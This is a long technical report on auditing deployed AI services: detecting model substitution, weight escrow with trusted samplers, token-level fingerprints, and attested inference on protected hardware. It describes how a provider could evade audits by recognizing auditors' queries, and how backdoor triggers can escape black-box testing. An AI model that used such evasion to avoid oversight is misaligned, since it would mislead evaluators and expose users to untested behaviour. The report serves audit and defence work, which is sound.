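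The evaluator could prepare such questions in March and reword them before sending them again. Fang and colleagues tried four other formats, including single questions in plain language, and the method still caught every substitution they tested without a false alarm. But a model with some extra training may remember the same facts and refuse fewer dangerous requests. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not secure against a provider who recognizes every question. They also acknowledge that if a provider routes audit questions differently from other traffic, the method's estimate of the substitution rate can be wrong for that other traffic.

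A private scoring rule helps against a provider who tries to match whatever the auditor measures. The auditor can choose the rule before collecting the answers, give a regulator its hash, and reveal the rule afterward. This doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because an honest service's ranks are uniform under any rule chosen in advance. It doesn't help if the provider always switches to the audited model for the auditor's queries, since those answers will pass under every rule.

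### Buying access as an ordinary customer

A provider can recognize an auditor even when she sends ordinary prompts, if they come from an account that it knows she uses for audits. The second source that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend can be the interface that ordinary users see. They cite a case from the 2024 European elections, when researchers noticed that TikTok's official API did not match what the public could see on the platform. Nobody could have discovered this from the API alone. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that the law should guarantee auditors access to public interfaces, and suggest that auditors change their network addresses and behave like ordinary users.

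Even without a reference from March, the evaluator can compare her audit account with an ordinary one in September by sending the same prompts from both at about the same time. If the test finds a difference, she can't assume her audit sample represents users. If it finds none, the provider may be treating both accounts as users or both as auditors.

An auditor also needs to test the same product that users buy. Fang and colleagues found seven resale platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. Their test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on only one. They could not determine the cause, but an auditor who bought only the expensive version would have missed most of the differences.

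A model's responses can depend on the route used to reach it, even when the name and version match. *The name is not the model* reports sending 100 harmful requests to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro by two routes in the same week. Eleven graders judged responses harmful on 57% of the requests by one route and 12% by the other. The gap persisted when both routes reported the same version string. An evaluator who tested only the safer route could have badly underestimated the risk to people using the other.

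An auditor is more likely to detect a substitute model by using several accounts. If a provider gives the substitute to a fixed 10% of accounts, an auditor who sends a thousand requests from one account has a 90% chance of never reaching it. If she sends one request from each of 29 accounts, there is a 95% chance that at least one goes to the substitute, although she would need more answers from that account to notice.

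### Using conversations that users donate

Transcripts donated by users avoid the problem of the provider recognizing an auditor's requests, provided that the users behaved normally and the provider couldn't predict who would donate. The provider answered those requests before the auditor was involved, so the answers come from the model that users receive. The proof about perfect switching therefore no longer applies.

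With a trusted sampler, the auditor can run the audited weights on each donated conversation and rank the answer the user received among the sampled answers. The rank-based test suits this because it needs only one answer per prompt from the service.

Without one, she can still check whether users receive the same model that she does. She takes each conversation up to and including the user's last message and resends it nine times from her own account. She then ranks the original answer among the nine new ones. If the service treats her and the users alike, all ten answers are exchangeable and the ranks are uniform. If it sends her to the March model and users to a substitute, the original answers will tend to stand out under a suitable scoring rule. Passing this check is evidence that her samples represent what users receive, so she can compare them with the March reference.

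The comparison is fair only if she reproduces the user's settings, including any stored memories and files, and resends the conversation soon afterward. She should also recruit donors in advance and take all their conversations from randomly chosen days. People who volunteer single transcripts will probably pick the strangest answers, which could make an honest service fail. She can guard against altered transcripts by having the donors' software record conversations as they happen. Donors must consent, and she must remove personal details before showing the conversations to anyone else.

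### Behavior that depends on an unknown trigger

Even if the provider doesn't switch anything, a trigger in the input may cause behavior that the model otherwise never shows. The trigger could be part of a deliberate backdoor or just a situation the auditor didn't test, such as a conversation with an abusive user.

Let ε be the probability that one of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, and δ the probability that a user's request does. If she draws m prompts at random, she misses the trigger entirely with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses this to show that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of harm in actual use. For any method, the expected error in the worst case is at least

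(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is the amount by which the trigger raises the probability of harm.

Suppose the trigger always leads to harm and appears in 20% of users' requests but only 1 in 100,000 of the auditor's prompts. With 250 prompts, she has a 99.75% chance of never seeing it. In that case, she couldn't tell a model with the trigger from a safe one, because both would give her answers from the same distribution. If she reported no harm, she would be wrong by 20 percentage points for the model with the trigger. If she reported 10%, she would be wrong by 10 points for either model. Srivastava's formula gives a more conservative minimum error of about 5 points.

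Choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava considers triggers scattered at random among all possible prompts, so every new prompt has the same probability ε of hitting one. If ε is 1 in 1,000, 250 prompts have at most a 25% chance of finding a trigger, however carefully the auditor chooses them. Real triggers may follow patterns that a search could find, but the auditor can't count on that.

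Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trigger can be easy to produce with a secret key but practically impossible to find without it. Every real request could then contain the trigger, while no feasible number of test prompts would include it. The proof requires that outsiders cannot run the trigger check themselves. In *Trust from afar*, a backdoor went undetected on every ordinary set of prompts, but a single query exposed it when the auditor used probes designed with the trigger in mind.

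If the March model already contained the trigger, a service proven to run the March weights would still harm users in a way that the March audit had missed. An inspector with access to the weights could look for signs of the trigger inside the model, but someone would first have to build a detector for a trigger that nobody had yet seen. The detector's accuracy would then matter more than the rarity of the trigger in tests. Srivastava's formula implies that if the detector were right 90% of the time, whether or not the trigger was present, about 62,000 requests from actual use and as many test prompts would be enough to estimate the rate of harm to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

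## Weights in escrow with a trusted party drawing samples

Several of the tests described so far need a copy of the March weights, which the evaluator doesn't have. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for AI services, points out that without the weights, an evaluator can only compare a closed service with its own past answers.

If the developer placed a copy of the weights in escrow with a custodian both sides trust, the evaluator could get most of the benefit of the weights without seeing them. A trusted sampler, either the custodian or a separate organization, would run the model on her prompts. No leading developer is known to have done this with a closed model, but most of the parts needed to do it exist.

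### How escrow would work

1. At the time of the March audit, the developer deposits the weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the serving software, the classifiers and a record of the settings.
2. The custodian computes the hash of the deposit and checks it against the commitment made at the audit. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, propose a similar check before remote evaluations, because a developer might otherwise submit a simpler or sanitized model.
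3. The sampler loads the model on an isolated machine and reruns some of the audit requests, to confirm that the deposited model reproduces the evaluator's transcripts.
4. In September, the evaluator sends her prompts to the public service and saves the answers.
5. She gives the sampler the same prompts, with the same conversation histories and settings. The sampler returns its answers in a signed file that includes the hash of the weights.
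6. She compares the two sets of answers.

The auditor should query the public service before she queries the sampler. Otherwise, if someone at the sampler leaked her prompts, the developer could prepare the service for them.

She could skip the third step by running the whole audit on the deposited copy. Her reference would then necessarily come from the audited model, as it does with open weights.

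The evaluator now has to trust the custodian and the sampler. She can check the sampler's work by including some March requests whose answers she already has, or by asking two samplers to run the same request with the same seed.

### What fresh samples make possible

The size of an archive limits every later test, but an evaluator with access to a sampler can enlarge both samples. About 14,000 answers from each side would usually be enough to detect a change of one percentage point.

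She can also try new prompts on the March model, such as a jailbreak published in August. She can give the sampler a user's long conversation and get reference replies with the same history. The sampler can supply the token probabilities for the rank-based test, the thresholds for API-TAIL and a fresh baseline answer for every round of the betting test.

The deposit can still help settle disputes about what a model did after the developer retires it and there is no public service left to test. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of regulatory proceedings against xAI over its Grok model in late 2025. Nobody could definitively distinguish the version that had produced harmful outputs from the one xAI deployed as a remedy. If xAI had deposited both versions, a sampler could have run the disputed prompts on each.

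### Checking an answer token by token

A trusted party with the weights can also check whether the audited model would have produced a particular answer. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, does this by repeating the random draw for each token.

Many inference engines choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token wins as often as its probability requires. If zᵢ is the score of token i, T the temperature and gᵢ the noise, the total is

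totalᵢ = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the weights and the seed can recompute the totals. The Token-DiFR score is the highest total minus the total of the token the service returned.

In the earlier example, three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. If the seed gives noise of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.4, so an honest service returns the second token and its gap is zero. Returning the first token would give a gap of 0.4, and returning the third would give a gap of 2.1. Rounding differences might change a total by 0.01, which would rarely change which token has the highest total.

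The verifier feeds the service's text through the model and repeats the draw at each position instead of generating its own answer, so one mismatch can't affect later draws. This matters most for models that reason at length. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in hardware and batch size alone altered the length of one small reasoning model's answers by up to 9,000 tokens, even at temperature zero.

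More than 98% of an honest service's tokens match the verifier's exactly. But a service with a small fault often matches more than 95%, so the verifier has to average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with honest runs. The table gives the AUC (1 is perfect) for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Change to the service | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
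| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The test detected the temperature change poorly, partly because it accepted two types of graphics chip as honest, which widened the range of normal gaps. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the service, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

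Token-DiFR is also hard to fool. A provider running a 4-bit model can adjust the temperature until its answers are as surprising, on average, as the genuine model's. This defeated a test based on average surprisal but not Token-DiFR. The experiments covered lower precision, wrong settings and sampling bugs, but not further training, so they don't show how quickly the method would catch a retrained replacement, which is the evaluator's main worry.

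Once the model is running, checking 10,000 tokens should cost a few cents. Generation costs a few dollars per million tokens, and the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. In practice, this lets it process three to five times as many tokens per second as it could generate.

A single long answer can be strong evidence, so when a provider substitutes another model on only some requests, the evaluator needs far fewer answers than a distribution test would require.

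### Getting the seeds

The service has to accept or disclose a seed for each request, and the verifier has to know how the service uses it. At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so no seed is needed. *DiFR* used temperature zero to check five public services running Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq and Silicon Flow were close to their advertised precision. Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, probably in large part because they used an older chat template and system prompt. An escrow deposit should therefore include the template as well as the weights.

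A dishonest provider could run the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures, so the verifier needs the sampling seeds to check ordinary traffic.

If the service attached a seed to every answer, users could donate their conversations and the sampler could check the exact answers they received. This would catch a provider that recognized every auditor and gave everyone else a substitute model. The provider couldn't easily avoid detection by inventing seeds, because it would need a seed that made the audited model produce nearly every token in the substitute's answer.

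### Fingerprints of the computation

A provider that won't disclose seeds could instead record traces of the model's internal computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the last hidden vector, the list of numbers from which the model computes its token scores.

Every 32 tokens, the service finds the 128 entries in this vector with the largest absolute values. It records their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for storing the full vectors of all 32 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B. A thousand-token answer needs about 8 kilobytes.

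The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest entries and compares them with the recorded ones. It uses only large entries because rounding affects them least. Computers store each number as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

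When the service and the verifier ran the same model on different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the service added a hidden system prompt, even one that only told the model to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when it used a different model. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues had used some of the same measurements to set the thresholds, so the perfect score on honest runs is weaker evidence than it seems.

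Recording the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a check took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC successfully in a real training run, to check text generated by the many independent computers that helped train the model. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and checking only random batches could reduce the work further.

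TOPLOC is less suited to detecting when a model has been replaced by a closely related one. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a change of model. *DiFR* proposes a more sensitive fingerprint, which compresses the whole activation vector by projecting it onto a few random directions. This fingerprint detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens.

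Like other records of a model's activations, neither fingerprint shows which model generated the text. But a provider that generates an answer with a substitute still has to run the text through the audited model to get a valid fingerprint. This removes much of the saving from using a cheaper model, so it should deter a reseller who wants to cut costs, but not a developer who wants to hide a dangerous change and can afford to run both models.

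### Making recomputation exact

Both methods have to tolerate rounding differences, so a small change to the model can go undetected if its effects fall within that tolerance. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

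Graphics chips divide long sums among many processing units. A server with few requests might split a 1,000-term sum into four parts of 250 terms to keep all its units busy, while a server with many requests might not split it at all.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines described how to make the computation batch-invariant, which means that the order of addition doesn't depend on the number of requests. The software fixes the size of each part, for example at 256 terms, so it always divides a sum of 1,000 terms into three parts of 256 and one of 232. Batch-invariant matrix multiplication ran at about 80% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library.

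According to *LLM-42* (2026), the widely used inference engines vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. *LLM-42* proposes an alternative in which the server generates tokens at full speed and then, before the user sees them, checks them in batches of a fixed shape and redoes any that fail.

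Batch invariance removes the effect of server load, but the sampler still needs the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. This could be awkward if the developer serves its model on several kinds of chip.

A server may not need special software to give reproducible results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference engines gave bit-identical results when the chip model, software, numerical precision, batch size and division of work among chips were the same. The exceptions were a few quantized-model routines that add numbers in an order that depends on timing. Of the conditions that must match, only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, and the provider can log it as one integer per step.

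Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. It reproduced a complete pass through a model with four billion parameters, far smaller than a leading closed model. If this approach scales, a sampler could check answers from chips it doesn't own. With exact recomputation, any difference would show that the provider's description of its model, hardware or software was wrong.

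### The risk of theft

The most serious objection is that every extra copy of the weights is another target for theft. Tlaie and Farrell list threats to remote evaluations that range from a password left in an unsecured file to government espionage. Developers also worry about distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model to imitate theirs. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, this is partly why the leading laboratories don't release even their older models, so the concern would remain after a model is retired.

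Some of the risk can be managed, because a sampler has to send out very little data. Tlaie and Farrell recommend isolating the network and limiting its bandwidth. At one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about six months, while sending 10,000 answers of five kilobytes each would take less than seven minutes. To make distillation harder, the sampler could limit the number of answers or return only a test result.

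These limits don't stop an insider from leaving with a disk. Encryption would help while the model is in storage, and *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes protected hardware that could report the hash of the weights without revealing them. Some developers already accept some risk of this kind in return for revenue when they offer their closed models through other companies' clouds. They would need a similarly strong reason to accept it for an audit.

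### Size and cost

The largest models need several terabytes of memory, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Storing a file of that size is easy, but running the model takes a small cluster. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 15 H200s just to hold its weights.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the company retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A sampler avoids most of this cost because it doesn't have to serve millions of users around the clock. It could rent a cluster for a day, run the evaluator's requests and shut the model down. Even at $5 per chip-hour, 16 chips would cost about $1,900 a day.

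A verifier that only checks answers could use a smaller machine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing the model into blocks of layers. The provider records the values that enter and leave each block, and the verifier loads selected blocks into protected memory and recomputes their outputs. The provider has to store these records for every request the verifier might check.

### Updates, filters and routers

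A developer that often retrains its model would have to deposit new weights each time. A stricter classifier wouldn't require new weights, but the custodian would need the new classifier and the date of the change. The March findings would still apply only to the March model. With both versions in escrow, the evaluator could rerun her prompts on the new one and measure how much each finding had changed. If the developer deposited the new version before releasing it, she could do this before the public used it.

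A full deposit lets the sampler run the model's classifiers and routing rules, but the sampler still can't easily recreate live search results, a user's stored memories or routing that depended on server load. This is another reason to compare the main model's answers separately.

A dishonest developer could blame every difference on a missing filter. The audit agreement can therefore treat a difference as unexplained until the developer deposits the missing filter and the sampler reproduces the service's answers with it.

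### A deposit that was never deployed

A developer might deposit one model and serve another. This could happen innocently, because auditors often test a pre-release version and intend their findings to cover the public one. Escrow doesn't prevent the mismatch but makes it easier to find, because the evaluator can compare the service with the sampler on launch day, while the developer still remembers what it changed.

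If the deposit doesn't match the model she audited, the rerun of her March requests should reveal it. If the deposit matches that model but not the public service, she has to rely on her comparison of the audited model with the public service. If the provider can recognize her requests, she would also need seeds or fingerprints for answers that ordinary users received.

### Who could hold the weights

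A government institute has legal authority and could have access to secure facilities. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). But a developer may hesitate to give its weights to a government that can also shut down its product.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts. The department has an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and couldn't verify users' nationality in time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order.

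A commercial escrow agent would have less power over the developer. Companies that depend on a supplier's software often ask the supplier to deposit its source code with such an agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. These agents have experience with deposits, contracts and file checks. But they usually store code and eventually hand it over, whereas a model's custodian would have to keep the weights secret permanently. The agent would probably also need a separate party with a suitable cluster to draw the samples.

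Several parties could share custody by encrypting the weights and dividing the key into five shares, any three of which would decrypt the weights, so that no single party could steal or misuse the model. This protection would lapse while the model was running, because an ordinary computer needs the decrypted weights. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but Tlaie and Farrell consider that technology far from ready for modern language models.

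Two parties who distrust each other could instead each run the same request on their own machines and release the answer only if the results were identical. Exact recomputation would make this practical, but the scheme would require a second copy of the weights.

The developer could also keep the weights on its premises and let inspectors supervise the sampling. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the most secure option in principle but hard to require across borders. Countries may see foreign inspections as intrusions, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Voluntary visits are possible now. The inspectors would have to control the machine that computes the hash and runs the model, because the developer's machine could report the right hash while running a different model.

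On-site sampling is probably the easiest arrangement for a developer to accept, since the weights never leave its premises. An outside custodian would give the evaluator more independence, especially if the developer later went out of business or refused to let inspectors in.

### What exists so far

Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights, which are the most important part of the deposit. Its November 2025 commitment covers all publicly released models, and future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

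Under the commitment, Anthropic keeps the weights itself and doesn't promise auditors access to them, so the arrangement isn't escrow. The commitment also doesn't mention publishing hashes or preserving the serving software. Researchers normally lose access to a model when it retires, though Anthropic writes in *Model deprecations* that it hopes to make past models public again. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

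Government institutes test some closed models before release, but a testing agreement doesn't by itself make an institute a custodian of the weights. In June 2026, an executive order told American agencies to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily share advanced models for review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the government still hadn't published the framework by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether developers could still share theirs with other governments.

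Working code exists for Token-DiFR, TOPLOC and batch-invariant software, but the published tests used open models much smaller than the leading closed ones. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented work on a prototype for recomputing a model's outputs, and Anjay Friedman of RAND discussed how to log inputs and outputs for later checks. Anthropic has separately committed to developing a prototype that would sign outputs to link them to specific weights.

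Secure sampling for international agreements is still only a proposal. Cankaya's work is meant for rival countries that want to check each other's claims about AI computing, where the inspected side would cheat only if it expected to escape detection. An evaluator with a cooperative developer could start with something much simpler. If the developer gave her the hash of the audited weights in March and preserved the files, a sampler could later use it to confirm that it had received the same model.

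## Attested inference on protected hardware

Attested inference lets the developer keep its weights and run them without the outside custody or supervision that escrow requires. The developer runs the model in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. The hardware signs a statement, called an *attestation*, of what this area has loaded. An auditor who trusts the hardware's manufacturer can then learn which weights produced an answer without seeing them.

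Processors from Intel and AMD can protect an entire virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips extend this protection to the graphics processor, which does most of a language model's arithmetic.

### From the chip to the answer

Suppose the evaluator recorded the hash of the audited weights in March. In September she wants evidence that the same weights produced a particular answer. The evidence is a chain of seven links, and the provider can cheat if any is missing.

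1. The chip contains a secret signing key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for it. The evaluator checks the certificate and confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked it. Without a certified key, the provider could write the whole attestation on an ordinary computer.
2. As the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the first software it loads, called a measurement. In the design that Cai and colleagues describe in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the measurement covers the core of the operating system, its options and a small start-up program, which then checks the rest of the disk. If nothing checked the disk, the provider could start the approved operating system and load any server program it liked.
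3. The evaluator compares the measurement with one that she computes from the server's published code. Someone also has to read that code because, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, attestation shows which program is running, not whether the program is benign. If she doesn't know the code, she can't believe anything the server reports in the later steps.
4. The server computes the hash of the weights as it loads them and adds it to the attestation. She compares it with the March hash. Without this link, she knows which program is running but not which model.
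5. She sends a nonce, a random number that she uses only once, and the hardware includes it in the attestation. Otherwise the provider could replay an attestation from March, when the right model was running.
6. The server generates a new pair of keys inside the protected area, keeps the private key there and puts the public key in the attestation. Otherwise the provider could show her a genuine attestation from one machine and answer her from another.
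7. The server signs each answer together with the prompt, the settings and the hash of the weights. She checks the signature with the public key from the attestation. Without signatures, the provider could alter or replace answers after they left the protected area.

The evaluator also has to keep its list of approved measurements current, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. An old version of the server may have a flaw that the provider knows how to exploit.

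### Measuring the weights as well as the code

The easiest mistake is to rely on the start-up measurement alone. It normally covers only the code, because the weights load later from a separate file. If the server doesn't hash that file, the provider can substitute a different model, and every certificate, measurement and signature will still be valid. The server should hash the copy of the weights in protected memory. If it hashed the file on an outside disk and then read it again, the provider could swap the file in between.

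Hashing the weights for every answer would be far too slow, since hashing a two-terabyte model at two gigabytes per second would take about 17 minutes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore hashes the weights once, at start-up. For each answer, the hardware signs that hash along with the inputs, the system prompt, the output and the verifier's nonce.

In that system, the hash covers both the base model and its adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behavior. An auditor should insist on this, because if the hash covered only the base model, the provider could add an adapter that made the model refuse fewer dangerous requests without changing the hash.

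An outsider can't compute the correct hash of a closed model's weights. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash, so that the model counts as unchanged as long as the name leads to the same hash. This works for the evaluator if she recorded the hash during her audit. A customer who first sees the hash after the audit can detect later changes, but she can't tell whether that hash belongs to the model the evaluator audited.

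### Tying the hash to an audit

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) solves this problem by running the audit itself in a TEE. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the auditor supplies encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the tests and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the overall result. The statement goes into a public log.

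When the developer later offers the model to users, a new TEE downloads the statement from the log, loads the weights, and shuts down if their hash doesn't match the one in the statement. Every answer then comes with a signed statement linking the model, prompt, answer and audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer can take that signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

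The published pseudocode leaves the audit result out of the signed data, although the paper's text includes it. A real system would have to sign the result, because otherwise a developer could attach a better one to a genuine signature. The pseudocode also omits protection against replayed messages, which Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge a real system would need.

A prototype was built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without graphics chips. Because memory was limited, it used a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B. The tests covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations, with 500 prompts from a benchmark for each.

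| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge score | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model, protected processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| 4-bit model, ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| 16-bit model, graphics chip | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but by the prices in the table, that is the ratio for the ordinary processor, and the protected one cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference comes from not using a graphics chip, since the protection only about doubled the cost.

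Because a TEE may be too small for the full model, the design optionally has the TEE compress the model beforehand and sign a statement linking the hash of the original to that of the compressed copy. The developer can then audit the copy and deploy the original. The statement proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, and their knowledge scores in the table differ by more than seven points. The evaluator should therefore audit the exact weights that the developer will deploy.

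### Certifying a property of private weights

A regulator may care more about whether a model refuses dangerous requests than about which model is running. *Attestable Audit*, a separate proposal that Takuma Imamura published in October 2026, shows how a developer could prove a property of a private file. Its premise is that a customer can learn from the hash of a closed program only that something with that hash is running, and has to trust the developer about everything else.

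In Imamura's scheme, an open-source testing program runs in a TEE, reads the private file and signs a certificate containing the file's hash, the test settings and the verdict. For a closed language model, the file would hold the weights, and the verdict could be a score for resisting prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads). An open-source server in another TEE reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the two hashes match, the customer knows the score is for the model she is using.

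The developer has to run the test only once for each version of the model. The certificate records a finished test, so it doesn't need a nonce, but the server's attestation still needs one. If the manufacturer revokes the TEE's firmware because of a security flaw, the certificate becomes invalid and the developer has to run the test again.

This could suit a developer that updates its model often. A regulator could require a new certificate for every new hash instead of checking whether the September model was the same as the March one. But a certificate covers only the behavior that the test measures. The developer could also run many tests and publish only the favorable results, so Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the certificates specify the required tests.

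The language-model version is still a sketch. Imamura's prototype runs on an Intel processor and uses a standard security scanner to check short Python programs.

### The cost of protection

Graphics chips with built-in protection are much faster than the Nitro prototype. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on a single Nvidia H100, with and without a TEE:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | With TEE | Without TEE | Overhead |
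|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 3% |

The bottom row matters most to a provider, because commercial servers handle many requests at once and providers charge by the token.

Two studies of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, both from companies that work on confidential computing, measured different performance losses from protection. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that protection reduced tokens per second by 13% to 27%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. In one of their tests, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5%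 on four chips and 3% on eight.

The studies attribute the slowdown to transfers between the graphics chip and the main processor, which have to go through an encrypted channel and each incur a fixed delay. The chip itself does arithmetic at almost full speed, but software that makes many small transfers slows down badly. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, one step of a model involved 181 separate instructions to the graphics chip. Protection made the step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a bundle. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one workload by changing a single setting.

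Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from software. Yin and Wang also ran most of their tests only once, so their exact percentages are uncertain. The running cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle if the model fits on one machine and the provider is willing to tune its software.

### Signatures without protected hardware

A provider can also sign its answers without a TEE. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding a receipt to existing APIs. The service hashes the customer's request and its own answer, then signs the two hashes together. If the answer arrives in pieces, it combines their hashes into a chain:

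chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Here Hᵢ is the hash of piece i, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The chain starts from the hash of the request. If anyone removes, alters or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the signed one.

A receipt identifies the issuer, whoever holds the signing key, but not the model. The issuer can use the same key to sign an answer from the March model, one from its replacement or text that an employee typed. Signing the model's name along with the answer wouldn't help, because the issuer chooses the name. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt.

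The receipt becomes evidence about the model if the signing key exists only inside a TEE that has attested the weights. AEX allows this by letting a TEE act as the issuer.

Even ordinary receipts would help an auditor. A reseller couldn't rewrite a developer's answer and keep the developer's signature valid. The developer couldn't deny having given the answers in the evaluator's March archive, and users who donated their conversations couldn't alter them unnoticed. A customer can also require a receipt, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. So far, Guan has tested a prototype only in local simulations.

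### Attesting every answer

If every answer from the public service came with a complete chain back to the March hash, a single valid signature would identify the weights that produced an answer, and the evaluator would hardly need a two-sample test for that purpose. If the settings also matched, her March findings would still apply, including those about rare behavior.

Attesting every answer would also make it harder for a provider to give auditors one model and users another. A provider that did this would have to send users answers without valid signatures, which the users' software could reject automatically. If only auditors checked signatures, the provider could attest only the answers it sent to them.

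A distribution test would still help find faults. The compiler bug that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025 didn't change the weights, so a TEE running the faulty software would have signed the bad answers too.

### Attesting only a reference run

A developer that doesn't want to move its whole service onto protected hardware could instead load the March weights into a TEE for a day and run the evaluator's prompts there. The evaluator would get a signed reference sample, with evidence that it came from the audited weights, and could use a two-sample test to compare it with samples from the ordinary, unattested service.

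The arrangement has most of the advantages of escrow, including fresh samples and new prompts, without requiring the developer to give anyone a copy of the weights. The developer must still preserve the weights and cooperate in September.

The developer also shouldn't be able to choose which samples to hand over. The TEE can prevent this by encrypting the answers so that only the evaluator can read them. It should also sign the whole batch as one list, so that missing answers are obvious. If the evaluator encrypts her prompts as well, the developer will see them only when she sends them to the public service.

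A reference run doesn't need to be fast. At 1.84 tokens per second, even the Nitro prototype would generate 250 answers of 50 tokens in about two hours, for less than a dollar. But the prototype can hold only a compressed model, and a reference generated from that model could make an honest service fail the test. The TEE therefore has to be large enough to hold the weights at their March precision.

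An attested run establishes where the reference came from, but it does not attest the service. The comparison can still miss a small change, and a provider that recognizes the evaluator's requests can answer them with the March model.

### Anthropic's prototype

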